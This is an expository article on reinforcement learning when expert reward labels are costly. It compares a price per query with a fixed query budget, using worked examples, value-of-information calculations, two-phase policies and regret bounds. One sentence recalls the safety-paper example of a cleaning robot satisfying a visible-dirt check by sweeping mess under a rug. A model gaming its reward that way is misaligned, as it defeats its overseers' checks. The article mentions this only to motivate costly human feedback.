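# Modelling the cost of expert reward labels: a price per query or a fixed query budget

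## Why an agent might have to pay to see its reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that scores what it has just done. Textbooks usually assume that the agent sees this number after every action at no cost. In many real tasks, however, a person has to produce it. A doctor examines the patient, for example, or a moderator reads a message and decides whether it broke the rules. Their time costs money, so the agent has to choose when seeing the reward is worth the expense, as well as which actions to take. Designers usually model this expense either by charging the agent a price each time it sees the reward or by limiting how many times it can do so.

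### The basic terms

Suppose a canteen cook makes one soup a day, tomato or lentil, for 100 working days. The reward for a day is the share of diners who enjoyed the soup, a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the cook doesn't know the average reward for either soup.

A policy is a rule that picks today's soup based on what the cook has seen so far. One policy is to make each soup five times and then stay with the one that did better. Another is to always make lentil. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds over which the agent acts and its reward counts, here 100.

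The cook's problem is a bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly picks one of A options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and its choices don't affect later rewards. Serving lentil soup on Monday doesn't change how much people like tomato soup on Tuesday. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a version in which each option has its own fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and every draw is independent. The standard examples in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) are a news site that picks a headline to show each visitor, a website that picks an advertisement, and a doctor who picks a treatment. When actions do affect what comes next, as moves in chess do, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which adds a state (in chess, the position on the board) to the rewards and actions.

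Regret measures how much reward the agent lost by not always choosing the best option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(a_t) the average of the option chosen in round t, then

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\big).$$

Suppose lentil soup averages 0.7 and tomato 0.5, and the cook serves tomato on 30 of the 100 days. The regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6. The cook could not have calculated this while choosing soups, because it depends on the true averages, so regret is a measure for someone analysing the policy from outside.

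### Reward that accrues unseen

If the cook now works behind a closed kitchen door, the diners still enjoy the soup or leave it, but the cook can find out which only by asking the head chef to spend half an hour in the dining room. Such a request is called a query, in which the agent asks an expert to reveal the reward of something it did. In every round, the agent now chooses which action to take and whether to query it.

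The reward counts towards the total whether or not the agent pays to see it. Schulze and Evans (2018) stress this point in their definition in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, because it means that an agent can lose reward by doing badly and never learn of it. The agent receives a reward in every round but doesn't see it unless it pays, whereas in a game where points are rare, it sees every reward and most of them are zero.

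An agent that pays to see its reward can still get other information for free. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent always observes the states it passes through, because it has to act on them, and that only the reward needs a query. For example, a self-driving car can track where it went, but a person has to judge how well it drove.

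Much of the work on the problem simplifies it by assuming that the answer to a query arrives at once and that the agent can ask only about its current action. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) state both assumptions explicitly in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. The first can leave out part of the cost, because an expert who must answer immediately has to be on call, which Krueger and colleagues note is itself costly. The second can be too restrictive, since many systems store what they did and send a selection to the experts later. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study that arrangement in *Which Rewards Matter?*, using a stored dataset that contains no rewards and a limit on how many states an expert may score.

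Their paper also illustrates why the question matters in practice. A language model can easily generate billions of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), while reliable human judgements of its output take a lot of organising. The gap is even larger in drug discovery. Software can list billions of candidate molecules, but confirming that just one can be made, binds to its target and is not toxic takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars.

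### The £5,000 trial

Schulze and Evans open with a medical trial of two treatments. Either one costs little to give. The main expense is the doctors' assessment of the outcome, at £5,000 for every patient added to the trial. After 200 trials, the difference between the treatments' mean evaluations is tiny, which raises the question of whether the trial should continue.

An ordinary bandit model has no term for the £5,000. In that model, the decision to explore further depends only on the estimated difference in reward between the options. If two treatments are nearly equal, exploring seems to carry almost no loss, because a patient given the slightly worse one loses next to nothing. Krueger and colleagues identify this as the basic difference between the two problems. An agent that observes rewards for free loses only the small gap between two close options each time it picks the wrong one,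 whereas an agent that has to buy each observation pays the full price every time, however small the gap. Close options also take the most observations to tell apart, so the agent pays the most when the choice makes the least difference to each patient.

The trial may still be worth continuing. With 100 patients on each treatment and success rates around one half, the standard error of the observed difference is about 7 percentage points, so a tiny observed difference is compatible with a real one of 5 points. Suppose the real difference is 5 points and the doctors are about to settle on the wrong treatment. If 10,000 patients are still to come, the mistake means 500 fewer recoveries. If the disease is rare and only 100 are to come, it means five fewer. Another 200 evaluations cost £1 million in both cases. The same 200 results can therefore justify continuing in one hospital and stopping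 in another. The decision depends on the price of an evaluation, the number of patients still to come (the horizon), and some view of what a recovery is worth in pounds (the exchange rate).

The standard models leave out the price of seeing the reward. Schulze and Evans think this is reasonable when an engineer writes the whole reward function in advance, since the expense ends before the agent starts acting. It stops being reasonable when people build the reward piece by piece while the agent runs, because the agent's behaviour then determines how much of their time it uses.

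### What an answer is worth

To decide whether one more evaluation is worth £5,000, the doctors need to estimate its value of information, which is the expected gain in future reward from the better choices an answer makes possible. The canteen is a small example, in which we assume that one answer settles the matter.

Tomato soup averages 0.6, lentil is equally likely to average 0.8 or 0.3, and 20 days remain after today. With probability ½, the cook learns that lentil averages 0.8 and switches to it, gaining 0.2 a day for 20 days. The value of information is therefore ½ × 0.2 × 20 = 2.

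Without the answer, the cook would stay with tomato, because lentil's expected average is only 0.55. To get the answer, the cook must serve lentil today, which loses 0.05 in expectation, so the query is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.95. Serving lentil today without asking would lose the same 0.05 and teach the cook nothing. An agent in an ordinary bandit always learns something by trying an option that looks worse, but here, as Krueger and colleagues observe, it should try such an option only if it also queries.

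Small changes to the numbers can greatly reduce the value of the answer. With one day left after today, it is 0.1. If lentil's average could only be 0.5 or 0.3, the answer would be worth nothing, even though the cook would be just as ignorant of it, because tomato would be the better choice in both cases. Krueger and colleagues give a clearer example from chess. Every game passes through the starting position exactly once, so learning the reward attached to that position cannot improve anyone's play. The problem therefore differs from active learning, an older field in which a program picks examples for a person to label, usually to build an accurate predictor. Here, accurate knowledge of the reward is useful only through its effect on later actions.

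Real answers are noisier than the one in the example. One day's report from the dining room would shift the cook's opinion but not settle it. The relevant quantity is therefore the expected value of sample information, which Krueger and colleagues take from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 statistical decision theory. An optimal agent queries when this value exceeds the price of the query. The rule is hard to compute because the value of one answer depends on which further queries the agent will make.

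### Where the problem came from

The question entered AI safety research in 2016 through Paul Christiano's informal online essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, credits the essay and brought its idea to a wider audience. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training run. Simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, can be checked every time, but the robot can satisfy them by sweeping the mess under the rug.

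In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its performance still depends on all of them. As a first experiment, *Concrete Problems* suggests showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward. The paper describes a more interesting version in which the agent itself requests the rewards that would teach it most. The stated goal of this version is to economize on both feedback requests and training time, but the paper gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

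In Kumar's (2016) profile, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that a person might need several hours to properly evaluate a decision that a machine made in one second, so people should spend those hours on the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. His example was a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event in the middle of a call. The phone has done nothing like this before and cannot determine whether the interruption was welcome, so a human should evaluate that decision.

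Krueger and colleagues formalised the problem at a workshop later in 2016, in a paper they put online in 2020. They called it active reinforcement learning and gave every query a fixed price. Schulze and Evans kept that definition, as did Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), which uses content moderation and chatbots as examples. In August 2026, *The Price of Knowledge*, by Schur, Lago and Fiez, allowed the price to differ from one action to another. Efroni and colleagues, in 2021, limited the number of queries instead of pricing each one.

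### The two objectives

Let r_t be the reward in round t, seen or unseen, and N the number of queries that the agent makes over the whole horizon. A policy π now covers both choices, the action and whether to query it. With a query cost c, an amount in units of task reward that the designer subtracts for each query, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

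With a query budget B, a limit on the number of queries with no charge for those made within it, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad N \le B.$$

As written, the budget caps the number of queries in every run, while a looser version would cap only the average across runs. Suppose the cook earns a total reward of 64 and queries the head chef ten times. At a price of c = 0.5 per query, the score is 64 − 5 = 59. Under a budget of B = 10, the score is 64, and the cook cannot make an eleventh query. A cook with a budget has no reason to leave a query unused if it might help even slightly, because unused queries are worth nothing at the end.

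Regret can also be defined with or without query costs. The cook's earlier regret of 6 excludes them; including them raises it to 11. Tucker and colleagues define both versions separately. Krueger and colleagues include query costs, as do Schur and colleagues, while Efroni and colleagues count only lost task reward. Regret bounds from different papers can therefore look comparable even when they bound different quantities.

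### What the designer has to decide

A modeller must first choose between a price per query and a fixed query budget, and the facts do not always settle the choice. A hospital that pays a doctor per evaluation faces something close to a price. A team with three weeks of an expert's time and no way to buy more has a fixed budget. Many cases fall between the two. Efroni and colleagues motivate their budget partly with recommendation systems, where repeated requests for feedback annoy the user, but annoyance that grows with each request could just as naturally be modelled as a cost.

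The designer must then choose a value for c or B. Schulze and Evans say that when c is large relative to the reward the agent can expect to earn, the agent should never query and should rely on its initial beliefs. When c is very small, it can query every time and use an ordinary algorithm. The interesting behaviour lies between these extremes, and a value of c that is wrong by a factor of ten can push the agent out of that range. For B, the extremes are zero and T. B is easier to choose because it is a count of queries, whereas c requires the designer to value an expert's half-hour in the same units as the agent's reward, such as enjoyment of soup.

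The last step is to check that the chosen price or budget had the intended effect, which is awkward because the only recorded rewards are those the agent queried. A sensible agent queries mostly early, while it is still unsure what to do, so the average of those rewards mainly reflects its performance while learning. To measure how well it performs afterwards, the designer has to pay for some evaluations that the agent did not request.

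## Charging a cost for each query

### The model

Schulze and Evans define the problem as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five parts make up an ordinary Markov decision process. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and τ is the horizon, written T above. The new part is c > 0, the query cost. The agent initially knows everything in the tuple except P and R.

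In each round the agent makes a paired choice (i_t, a_t), where a_t is an action and i_t is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it doesn't. Its return is

$$\text{Return} = \sum_{t} \big(r_t - c\, i_t\big).$$

The return includes every reward in full, even those the agent doesn't see. For example, if an agent earns rewards of 1, 0 and 1 in three rounds and queries only the second, at a cost of c = 0.3, its return is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, although the only reward it has seen is 0.

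The pairing doubles the number of actions, because the agent can take each one with or without a query. When the agent doesn't query, it receives a blank symbol that Schulze and Evans call the null reward, and its beliefs about R stay as they were. With that change, the problem has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning under uncertainty.

The same subtraction works for other kinds of feedback. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the agent can ask a rater which of two actions is better, which reduces its reward for that round by c. The algorithm's core idea is to ask only when the two highest expected rewards are close. However, closeness alone is a poor reason to ask, as the £5,000 trial illustrates.

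### When a query is worth its cost

An exact solution plans over the agent's beliefs as well as over the states of the world. In a bandit there are no states, so the belief is all that changes. Let W_n(b) be the highest expected return available with n rounds left and belief b, and let μ_b(a) be the average reward that the agent expects from action a. If it takes a without querying, it can expect

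$$\mu_b(a) + W_{n-1}(b),$$

because its belief doesn't change. If it takes the same action and queries, it can expect

$$\mu_b(a) - c + \mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(b')\big],$$

where b′ is its belief after the answer. The immediate reward is the same in both expressions, so querying is better exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(b')\big] - W_{n-1}(b) > c.$$

The left side is the long-run value of information. It covers every later choice that the answer might improve, including later decisions to query, and subtracts the cost of those later queries. The agent must also count any immediate reward it gives up by taking an action to learn about it, as the cook did with the lentil soup.

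When actions also change the state, the planner treats the state and the belief together as one larger state. Schulze and Evans show that the query problem then reduces to a known form, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, so any method that solves such a process exactly would also decide correctly when to ask.

The problem can rarely be solved exactly. If each option gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the belief is just a count of successes and failures for each option, but Krueger and colleagues put the number of possible beliefs on the order of T^(2K) for K options over T rounds. With 100 rounds, that is about 10^8 beliefs for two options and about 10^40 for ten.

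The usual exploration methods, such as optimism and Thompson sampling, don't help either. Both plan as if some guess at the rewards were true, so the agent sees no reason to query them. Planners that simulate the future can also fail to query. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent gives up too early if it stops querying once the value of one more answer falls below the query cost c, because one answer usually doesn't change which option the agent prefers.

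### A worked example: one batch of labels

Suppose a support team sends its customers a standard reply, and someone proposes a new method of drafting replies. An expert can compare a new reply with the standard one and label it +1 if it is better or −1 if it is worse. The standard reply is the baseline, so its reward is 0. Each reply from the new method earns +1 with probability 0.7 if the method is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and −1 otherwise. The team thinks the new method has a 0.2 chance of being good. The team will choose either the standard reply or the new method and use it 1,000 times.

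Before picking, the team can order labels on trial replies at a price of c each. No customer receives these replies, so their reward doesn't count and they use up none of the 1,000. The team orders all its labels in one batch and sees all the results at once.

A good new method earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per use on average, or 400 over the 1,000 uses, and a bad one loses 400. With no labels, switching would earn 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 400 = −240 in expectation, so the team would keep the old method and earn 0. If the team knew for certain whether the new method was good, it would switch only if it was and earn 0.2 × 400 = 80 in expectation, so no number of labels can be worth more than 80.

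The odds start at 4 to 1 against the new method. Each +1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each −1 divides them by 7/3. One +1 raises the probability that the new method is good from 0.20 to 0.37, so the team still keeps the old method. Two raise it to 0.58, so the team switches. For any batch, the team therefore switches if the +1s outnumber the −1s by at least two.

The gross value of m labels, before paying for them, is

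$$V(m) = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \max\Big\{0,\; 400\big[\,0.2\,P(k \mid \text{good}) - 0.8\,P(k \mid \text{bad})\,\big]\Big\},$$

where k is the number of +1s. With five labels, for example, the team switches if at least four are +1. That happens with probability 0.528 if the method is good and 0.031 if it is bad, so V(5) = 0.2 × 0.528 × 400 − 0.8 × 0.031 × 400, which comes to 32.4 before rounding the probabilities.

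| Labels, m | Gross value, V(m) | Value per label, V(m)/m | Added by the last label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 5.20 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 6.27 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 6.34 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 6.48 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 37.0 | 6.17 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 42.6 | 6.08 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 45.9 | 5.74 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 50.3 | 5.59 | 4.4 |

The team should order the number of labels m that maximises V(m) − cm. If c is above 6.48, every batch costs more than it is worth, so the team should order nothing. It should order five labels if c is between 5.07 and 6.48, and seven if c is between 3.86 and 5.07. At c = 6, five labels leave a net gain of 32.4 − 30 = 2.4. At c = 5, seven labels leave a net gain of 7.6, compared with 7.4 for five.

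When the price c falls below 6.48, the best number of labels to order jumps from zero to five, so ordering one to four is never best. Six is never best either, because an even batch can end with the +1s ahead by exactly two, and the case for switching is then so weak that the extra label adds little.

The first label is worth nothing on its own, so a team that valued labels one by one would never get to the second. Economists have known about this problem since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when only finitely many actions are worth taking, each is best over a range of beliefs, so information that moves a belief only slightly within that range is worthless. He also shows that the result depends on the form of the information. If the team could choose the most useful information of any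 given amount, even a very small amount would have value, perhaps as a rare but almost conclusive signal. The team has no such choice with labels, because each one always multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3.

The value of a label also depends on the team's starting beliefs. If the team had thought the chance of a good method was 0.35, one +1 would have made it switch, and a single label would have been worth 20. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) finds the same dependence in a model where news arrives as occasional successes. For a decision-maker who is already confident, the first bit of observation has positive value only if one success is enough to reverse the decision.

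Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find that the same irregularity causes trouble for algorithms that divide a budget of observations among several alternatives. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) offers a simple test for it. The experimenter calculates the value of one experiment, then the value of the same experiment with its precision doubled, as if it had run twice. If the value per repetition rises, looking one experiment ahead gives very little guidance, and the experimenter should use the average value over several repetitions instead. In the support team's case, that average peaks at five labels with a value of 6.48, which is also the highest price at which any batch is worth ordering. The peak doesn't determine the best order size, though. At c = 5, ordering seven labels is better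 than ordering five.

### Buying the labels one at a time

If the team sees each label before deciding whether to buy another, it can stop as soon as the results look bad. The first label is −1 with probability 0.62, so most of the time the team can stop almost immediately.

Suppose the team keeps the old method as soon as the −1s outnumber the +1s, and switches once the +1s lead by three. This rule has a gross value of 32.4, the same as a batch of five labels, but uses only 2.3 on average.

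The team can do better still by fitting the rule to the price. At c = 6, the best rule is to give up when the −1s lead by two and switch when the +1s lead by five. With this rule, the team buys 5.7 labels on average and nets 27.5, compared with 2.4 for the best batch. The highest price at which the team should buy any labels rises from 6.48 to about 14.6.

The first label is now worth buying because it helps the team decide whether to buy a second, even though it still can't change the choice by itself. Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach*, built their stopping rules on this point. Their rules compare the cost of sampling with the value of the option to continue, whereas earlier rules counted only the expected gain from the next stage. Their simplest case resembles the support team's, with one known standard, one unknown alternative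 and a fixed cost per sample, but the alternative's average can take any value. The best policy is to keep sampling while the estimated average lies within a band around the standard, and the band narrows as results accumulate. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* derives the optimal procedure for the same comparison and uses it to build rules for choosing among several unknown alternatives.

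These gains assume that c stays the same when the team buys labels singly, which in practice it often doesn't. *Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Hypothesis Tests* criticises much of the theory of sequential testing on this ground, since n single experiments often cost much more than one experiment of size n. An expert who has to reopen the files for every reply may charge more for each one. If buying singly raised the price from 5 to 14, the team would net 1.6 that way, compared with 7.6 from a batch of seven.

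### Why a bandit agent asks first and then stops

In the full model, the actions the agent queries also earn reward and use up rounds, so it has to decide when to query as well as how often. For a bandit with a constant cost c per query, Krueger and colleagues show that the best policy queries for some number of rounds and then never queries again. If the agent doesn't query in one round, it starts the next with the same knowledge and one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth c before can't become worth it later.

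Tucker and colleagues reach the same conclusion without assuming that the agent is optimal. If an agent decides whether to query by applying any fixed rule to what it has observed, it will never query again after a round without a query, because it has observed nothing new and the rule keeps giving the same decision. An algorithm designer therefore only has to decide when the agent should stop querying, which is a simpler problem than deciding when it should query.

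Schur and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each action x has its own price c(x). Prices can differ because an expert can check a short factual answer quickly, while a long mathematical derivation or a legal argument takes much more work. They show that for any policy, there is a two-phase policy with the same expected regret, including query costs. The two-phase policy queries in every round up to some point, then repeats a single action without querying. The equality holds whatever the true average rewards are, so a designer can consider only two-phase policies without increasing expected regret.

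The proof constructs the two-phase policy. Suppose a cook queries on three scattered days out of ten and, on the other seven, serves tomato soup three times and lentil soup four times. The new policy runs a simulated copy of this cook. Whenever the copy queries a soup, the new policy serves that soup on the next real day, queries it and passes the answer back to the copy. Whenever the copy serves a soup without querying, the new policy adds the soup's name to a list and uses no real day. After three real days, all the queries are done and the list has three entries for tomato and four for lentil. The policy then draws one entry at random and serves that soup for the remaining seven days.

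If lentil averages 0.7 and tomato 0.5, the original cook loses 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on the unqueried days. The new policy has a 3/7 chance of committing to tomato, which loses 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is also 0.6. A cook with beliefs about the soups can do better than the random draw by committing to whichever soup looks better after the three answers.

The result assumes that each action's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that an unqueried round reveals nothing. It also assumes that the agent knows the prices and that they stay fixed over time. If the expert were going to charge half as much next week, waiting to query could be better. Early and late rounds must count equally because the proof moves queries to the front. The result also applies only to averages. The original cook is certain to lose 0.6 on the unqueried days,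 while the new policy risks losing 1.4, and a hospital might care about that difference even though the means are equal.

Different prices do change what the agent should do in the querying phase. When similar actions have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an expensive action by querying a cheaper one that resembles it. Schur and colleagues' main algorithm, C3-GP, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's average reward. It uses the action with the highest lower estimate as a benchmark and scores each other action based on how much better it might be. Among actions that could still plausibly be best, a higher price lowers the score. When no score is above a threshold, the agent stops querying and commits to an action.

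Schur and colleagues tested this on records from a power station, which they sorted into 16 groups of similar operating conditions. Choosing a group earned a reward equal to the electricity output in one of its records. Seeing that output cost between 1 and 5, with the price drawn at random for each group. C3-GP did better than a second algorithm of theirs that gives less weight to price, and both did better than two earlier algorithms from Tucker and colleagues at every horizon tested. Tucker and colleagues designed the earlier algorithms for a single constant price, and Schur and colleagues ran them as if every query cost the maximum, which weakens the comparison.

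The two-phase result no longer applies when the agent gets free information between queries. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees something about each case before it acts, such as the text of a message it has to moderate. A strange message can make a query worthwhile long after the agent has stopped asking about ordinary ones. Tucker and colleagues therefore treat this setting separately, and *The Cost of Information* studies a version in which the learner chooses what to observe in every round and pays a cost for it. An agent that moves between states also gets free information, because it sees where its actions lead. Krueger and colleagues note that it is sometimes best to learn where actions lead first, so that the agent can use its queries on the states that matter.

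### Answers that cannot change a choice

Schulze and Evans use two small environments to show which states matter. In both, the agent knows where each action leads but not its reward, and has a real choice at only one state, the fork.

In Late Fork, the agent passes through a fixed series of states and reaches the fork at the end. Suppose it earns X on the way and then either L or R, depending on which branch it takes. Its total is X + L or X + R, so X doesn't affect which is larger. The agent should query only at the fork, however low the price, because it can't avoid the earlier states.

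In Early Fork, the agent chooses one of two paths at the start and has no further choices. It should still be willing to query in every state, because each reward counts towards its path's total, and the totals determine which path the agent should take in the next episode. A rule such as "query only where there is a choice" would be a mistake here, because it would skip every state after the first. The agent should instead consider whether an answer could change any choice, including one that comes earlier in the episode.

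The case against querying in Late Fork also depends on the agent being unable to learn anything about the reward at one state from the reward at another. If the unavoidable states resembled the branches, querying those states could help the agent choose a branch and might be worth the price.

An agent that asks selectively doesn't always do better. Schulze and Evans compared their planner, BAMCP++, with a simple method that queries every action the first few times the agent takes it, whether or not the query is useful. On a Late Fork with a maximum total reward of 30 over 30 episodes, the planner scored 28.2 on average and the simple method 26.1. Over 50 episodes, with a maximum of 50, the simple method scored higher, with 46.3 against 45.2. The simple method had more time to make up for its wasted queries, while the planner had to plan further ahead with the same number of simulations per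 decision.

### Two practical rules

Since exact planning is out of reach for most problems, Krueger and colleagues propose approximate rules. The one for bandits, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic, is to query if and only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret of committing now}).$$

Here m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. The regret on the right is the total the agent expects to lose if it picks the option that currently looks best and never queries again. Because the left side includes the cost of all the queries needed to change the agent's choice, the rule avoids the mistake of valuing one answer at a time.

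To estimate m̂, Krueger and colleagues find the option with the smallest value of (n + 1) × gap, then square that value and double it. Here n is the number of answers so far about that option, and the gap is how far it appears to trail the best. With nine answers and a gap of 0.2, this gives 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8 queries. With 39 answers and the same gap, it gives 128. As answers accumulate, changing the agent's choice of option takes more queries, and eventually the agent stops querying.

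For the support team, the expected regret of keeping the old method is 80, and it takes at least two labels to change the decision. With m̂ = 2 and α = 1, the rule would have the team buy labels at any price below 40. The true limit is about 14.6 when the team buys labels one at a time, so α would have to be about 0.36 to match it. The rule sets the limit too high because it compares the cost of two labels with the whole regret, as if two labels would remove all of it. Schulze and Evans had a similar problem when they adapted the rule to environments with states, replacing m̂ with a constant chosen by hand. The agent queried far too much without careful tuning, so they tuned the rule separately for each environment.

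Krueger and colleagues' rule for environments with states sets a number of queries for each action a in each state s:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}.$$

E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the value per episode of knowing the reward R(s, a), and k sets how readily the agent queries. The "greedy" estimate of VOI compares the current agent with one that also knows R(s, a). The "omniscient" estimate compares an agent that knows every reward except R(s, a) with one that knows them all. The greedy estimate can miss rewards that matter only in combination. On a long path in Early Fork, for example, knowing any single reward may not change the agent's choice, although knowing several would.

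For the support team, E is 1,000 uses and perfect knowledge is worth 80/1,000 = 0.08 per use, so N = 80k/c. With k = 1 and c = 6, the rule gives 13 labels, but the best batch size is five. With c = 10, it gives eight, but the best size is zero. The formula uses the value of knowing a reward perfectly, but a query gives only one noisy sample of it. As Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, the formula also leaves out what the agent gives up to reach a state it wants to ask about.

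In their experiments, the rule also tended to make too many queries. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, agents using it with k = 1 earned more task reward than the alternatives, but their query costs were so high that they did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help. The rule did better than the alternatives in an environment much like Late Fork, with a long unavoidable stretch before the only choice. Knowing the rewards along that stretch has a VOI of zero, so the formula assigns those states no queries, whatever the values of k and c.

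## Setting a limit on the number of queries

Krueger and colleagues' rules all need a value for c, and designers often have no good way to find one. For the recommendation services mentioned earlier, Efroni and colleagues see no clear way to measure users' annoyance in the same units as recommendation quality. They consider it more natural to limit the number of requests, which doesn't require converting one into the other.

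A limit also suits how organisations plan staffing. If a hospital has booked a doctor for three weeks, it pays for the same hours whether or not the agent uses them. A hard limit caps the expense of every run as well, whereas a price only influences it. At c = 6, the support team's best rule for buying labels one at a time uses 5.7 labels on average, but a series of mixed results could make it buy many more.

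The designer still has to judge what the answers are worth, because someone must decide whether to book the doctor for three weeks or six. But that is a decision about hours and money, the kind managers often make.

### Kinds of budget

A hard budget of B queries applies to every run. An average budget only requires that E[N] ≤ B, so some runs can use more if others use fewer. The difference can be large. With a hard budget of three labels, the support team may as well use all three, for a gross value of 18.8. With an average budget of 2.3 labels, it can keep the old method as soon as the −1s outnumber the +1s and switch once the +1s lead by three. This rule has a gross value of 32.4. About one run in six needs more than three labels, but many runs stop after a single −1, which keeps the average within budget.

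A team with one expert who is free for one afternoon has a hard budget. An average budget makes sense only if someone can pool labels across many runs, as an agency serving dozens of such teams could.

Budgets also differ in when the queries become available. Efroni and colleagues write B(t) for the total released by round t, so the agent can query in round t only if it has made fewer than B(t) queries so far. The whole budget might be available from the first round, or it might grow steadily or in weekly instalments. Queries can also use different amounts of the budget, for example if the designer sets it in expert hours. These amounts reduce the remaining budget but not the agent's reward.

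In all these versions, unused queries carry over to later rounds, and Efroni and colleagues leave budgets that expire as an open problem. This is a serious gap when people answer the queries, because a doctor who has nothing to evaluate on Monday doesn't have extra hours on Tuesday.

### Keeping track of what is left

Under a hard budget, the decision to query depends on the number of queries left, as well as on the agent's belief and the number of rounds left. Let W_n(b, q) be the highest expected task reward with n rounds left, belief b and q queries left. If the whole budget is available from the start, querying a given action is better than taking it without a query when

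$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(b',\, q-1)\big] > W_{n-1}(b,\, q).$$

This condition does not include the query price c, but each query reduces the remaining budget q by one, so the agent has to weigh the answer against others it might want later.

Suppose a moderation system will run for months, but its expert leaves after tomorrow. An answer about today's message would add 2 to the system's later reward. An answer about tomorrow's message is equally likely to add 0, if the message is routine, or 6, if it is strange. With one query left, the system should wait, because tomorrow's answer would add 3 on average. With two left, it should ask today, since it can still ask tomorrow. If each query instead has a price of c = 1 and there is no limit, the system should ask today regardless of how many queries it has already made.

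The first query that the system saves for tomorrow is worth 3, and a second would be worth nothing. This gain from having one more query in the budget is called the shadow price of a query. Under a budget, it takes the place of c, but it changes as the agent uses up its queries.

### The least regret a budget allows

Efroni and colleagues prove a limit on how well any agent can do with B queries, T rounds and A options. For every strategy that makes at most B queries on average, there is some bandit in which its expected regret, excluding query costs, is at least

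$$\frac{1}{140}\min\Big\{T\sqrt{A/B},\; T\Big\}.$$

The proof starts with a bandit in which every option succeeds half the time. The agent can't study every option thoroughly, so on average at least one option gets at most 15B/A queries and is chosen in at most 5T/(4A) rounds. The proof then raises that option's success rate by ε = (1/35) min{√(A/B), 1}. With so few queries, the agent sees almost the same results as before, so it still chooses the improved option in at most three quarters of the rounds. It loses ε in each of the other rounds, which make up at least a quarter of the total, and ¼ × 1/35 gives the factor of 1/140.

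The constant is small, so the formula is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size. With B/A answers about each option, the agent's estimates are off by roughly √(A/B), and it can't reliably detect a smaller gap between options. Cutting the budget to a quarter doubles the bound. If B = T, the bound is proportional to √(AT), as in an ordinary bandit. If there are fewer queries than options, the bound is proportional to T, so the agent may keep losing reward at the same rate for as long as it runs.

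When queries use different amounts of the budget, the sum of those amounts over all the options replaces A in the formula, apart from a logarithmic factor. If querying one option uses far more of the budget than querying the others, that option can largely determine the bound.

The bound applies to average budgets, but Efroni and colleagues' algorithms come within logarithmic factors of it while keeping to a hard budget. In the worst case, an average budget therefore helps by at most logarithmic factors. It helped the support team a lot because one or two labels were usually enough to identify a bad method, but in the worst-case bandit the gap between arms is so small that hardly any run can identify the best arm early.

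### Spending the budget early

In a plain bandit with a fixed budget, the agent loses nothing by making all B queries in the first B rounds. Efroni and colleagues show how to convert any policy that stays within the budget into one that does this, with the same expected regret, excluding query costs. As in Schur and colleagues' two-phase result, the new policy takes the queried actions first. If the original policy leaves some queries unused, the new policy makes them anyway and ignores the answers.

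A similar approach works in a contextual bandit if the contexts come at random from a fixed distribution and the designer sets the budget schedule in advance. Efroni and colleagues' greedy method runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and queries whenever the budget allows. Otherwise, it follows a decision rule chosen at random from those the algorithm used in earlier queried rounds. In a plain bandit, the method's regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors.

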